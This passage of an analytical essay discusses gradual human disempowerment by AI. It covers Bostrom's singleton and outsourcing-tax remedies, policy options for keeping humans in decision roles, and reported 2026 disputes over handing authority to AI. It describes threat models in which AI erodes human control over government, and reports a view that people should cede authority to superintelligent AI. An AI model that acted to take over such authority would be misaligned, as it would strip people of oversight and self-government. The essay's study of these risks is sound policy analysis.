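Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe each change making the next one worse but leave out the people who would fight back. Jedlička wants an explicit account of how people interpret these changes, organise and clash. English textile workers resisted mechanisation by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

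Jedlička also expects people to act on what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A serious political conflict over AI could therefore begin before AI can do most jobs. The outcome might differ by region, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. The single, worldwide decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would then be one of several possibilities.

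Kulveit and colleagues name some ways people could lose influence, including the loss of income tax, the automation of the police and lobbying by AI companies. They also suggest that a government with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they grew. But here they assume a government already willing to treat its citizens as a threat. They say much less about how democracies would reach that point while voters still had power.

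History doesn't clearly favour Jedlička either. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023, but if studios no longer needed writers, a strike would cost the studios nothing. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when most people still have jobs and the danger seems remote. Premise 6, that nobody coordinates to stop or redirect the process, is a forecast about politics that people could still make false.

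### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers how to protect human-type minds from uploads that outsource their functions. He rejects trying to prevent such uploads from appearing. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and a society that blocked every risky change in its members would have to forbid experiment and growth. The alternative is to change the incentives that favor such uploads.

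The crudest method is to ban outsourcing, which would also forbid it where it is most useful. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise human-type minds, so that outsourcing continues only where the gains are large. In the earlier example, the outsourcers' wealth grows by 10% a year and the hobbyists' by 9%, so moving 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth to the hobbyists each year would keep the two groups equally wealthy. Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate the unconscious systems, since many of them would be harmless or useful, as other species are to people now.

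People who value human-type minds could in principle pay for them without state help. Bostrom gives three reasons this might fail. The first is that the hobbyists might be unable to keep their property, as he argued when discussing the outsourcers' political influence. The second is that their values might change. If a few hobbyists in each generation turned to outsourcing and fewer came back, the group would shrink even if nobody took its property.

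The third reason is free riding. A million people might all want human-type minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else. The same can happen with ordinary jobs. The parents in a town might all want human teachers to remain available, yet each family might save money by buying machine lessons until the last school closed. A tax could keep human teachers available when the families' separate choices would not.

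Bostrom argues that such policies would last only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Without one, a country that taxed its most productive members to support less productive ones would grow more slowly than countries that didn't. Selection would then occur between countries, and those that protected human-type minds would shrink, give in or abandon the policy early because they foresaw these outcomes.

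A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of great powers, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. Bostrom also considers what would happen if there were no singleton and the two kinds of minds went to war. They would probably not line up on opposite sides, because alliances would shift. Some human-type minds might end up among the winners, with permanent guarantees. But the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, formed only through a war.

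Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should try to create a singleton now, since one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Drago and Laine take this danger more seriously than the competition that worries him. They cite the Soviet Union, where the communists promised that the state would wither away after it had done its work, but Stalin used its powers to rule by terror. They would rather spread AI widely and build defences against its misuse, so that no disaster gives governments a reason to centralise control.

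### What one country could afford alone

Bostrom is right that a handicap in growth adds up, but how quickly depends on its size. The table compares two hypothetical countries whose economies start at the same size. One has no protective rules and grows by 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's scenario after machines learn every task. The other gives up some growth to protect human roles.

| Growth with the rules | Share of the two economies after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
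|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 14% | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| 2% | 19% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

A country could keep a rule for generations even if it reduced its growth by half a percentage point. If the country refused to automate at all, its economy would soon be vastly smaller than that of a neighbour that did. It might still be pleasant to live in, and small countries do survive next to large ones. But its safety would depend on the restraint of that neighbour, which would probably have a vastly larger army too.

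A national ban on replacing people with AI would put a country near the bottom row. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore see such limits as stopgaps that would work much better with international agreement.

A tax on AI revenue could pay for human teachers, nurses and judges. One country could sustain a modest rate on its own, but a high rate might lead companies to move their computers abroad. A government could reduce this problem by taxing AI companies' sales inside the country, wherever their computers are, though its exporters would still compete with firms that paid no such tax.

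Reserving decisions for people need not burden companies much. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires company directors to be human. Companies can comply easily because directors meet only a few times a year. For the same reason, the rule may do little to preserve human influence, since a director can read out an AI system's advice and vote for it.

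*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more demanding version. People would have to deliberate on certain important public decisions even where AI would be faster, because a society that stops making such decisions forgets how to make them. Agencies that work on long-term problems would have protected budgets. Sahoo accepts the resulting loss of efficiency. In a simulation, human capacity was irreversibly lost after 15–20 years, or after 25–35 years with more conventional safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but don't confirm it.

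A country acting alone could reserve constitutional changes, criminal sentences and the choice of long-term goals for people, because a month's delay seldom matters. It couldn't do the same for missile defence if an enemy's system reacted in milliseconds. A treaty could cover weapons, but the parties would need a way to check that a person really made the decision.

Another option, suggested by Kulveit and colleagues, is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with the AI systems of companies and governments. A tenant's delegate could read every planning application in the city and object to the ones that affected the tenant. Delegates would cost the economy little, so a country could introduce them on its own. They would work less well for the tenant if the landlord could afford one with a thousand times as much computing power. A delegate also needs information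 about what its user wants, and people who left all their judgments to it would have the problem described earlier for users who let a chatbot form their opinions.

### Technology that keeps people useful

Most of these measures protect people whom the economy no longer needs. Drago and Laine instead want to keep people useful for as long as possible, so that companies and governments have their own reasons to invest in them. They would put less effort into AI agents that do whole jobs and more into tools that leave part of the work to a person. The tools they list include better user interfaces, augmented reality and brain-computer interfaces, which they think should not require surgery. They would also help small businesses train AI on their local knowledge and keep control of it.

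This is an augmentation strategy, but they don't present it as a lasting one. They accept that AI could in principle do every task a person can, and expect the period in which people and AI work best together to last at least a few years. Extending that period would give voters time to understand what is happening and let more people acquire savings, skills and shares in the AI economy. One drawback they mention is that tools that help the best performers most could widen the gap in incomes and so concentrate power.

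A single country could easily afford such tools while they made its workers more productive, and firms would buy them without encouragement. Once AI alone outperformed workers who used them, the tools would need a subsidy. Drago and Laine suggest that each person could then have an AI agent that uses their taste and local knowledge to earn them money, which the state would tax as the person's own income. But if a firm could get equally good work from an agent not tied to any person, the person would keep earning this money only if the law required it.

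Drago and Laine see augmentation as a way to gain time for better institutions. Millidge would instead use regulation to keep AI systems from becoming independent for as long as possible, until people could upload themselves and merge with AI as equals. The two plans are compatible in the short run. In the long run, Millidge's depends on a form of augmentation that nobody has yet achieved, while Drago and Laine's depends on democratic institutions that would still serve people who were no longer needed in the economy.

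### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people or AI should make decisions. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think people will and should hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer but losing all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

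Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy, which its defenders have always praised as more efficient. He thinks people should refuse both even if they are more efficient. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI, and had predicted in late 2024 that AI systems would be leaders who gave orders to humans.

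Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs society and AI that performs a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is reasonable for any single task, but in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose influence over government without anyone handing it to AI. Companies automate one task after another, the state comes to depend on the companies' taxes instead of its citizens' work, and voters lose bargaining power even though elected politicians remain in office. Wang's and Altman's companies also sell products that automate work, and Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of talking about human control without building anything different.

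CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports Amodei's suggestion that some uses of AI may need to be slowed or paused so that workers can adapt. This would address the loss of roles more directly than a promise that humans will stay in charge. But a company that paused alone would probably lose customers to competitors, so a pause would need a law or an agreement among companies.

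On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international rule that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads it in 2027. People would have to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work. Governments would keep AI from criminals and direct it towards uses such as medicine.

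None of these guardrails reserves a job or a decision for a person. A country could meet all of them while AI did nearly all the work, as long as somebody could switch it off. They still matter for keeping human roles, because a government that can't control AI can't enforce a tax on it or a ban on its owning property. It is uncertain whether governments will have that control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

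A year earlier, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi had asked the G20 for something closer to a reserved role for humans. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* quotes him as saying that ultimate responsibility for decisions must always remain with human beings. That statement doesn't specify whether the responsible person has to make the decision or only take the blame for it.

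Britain could keep human judges and ministers by passing its own laws, but it couldn't decide alone how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of US President Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a priority. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham wants the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, though he acknowledges that the world can't wait until then to act.
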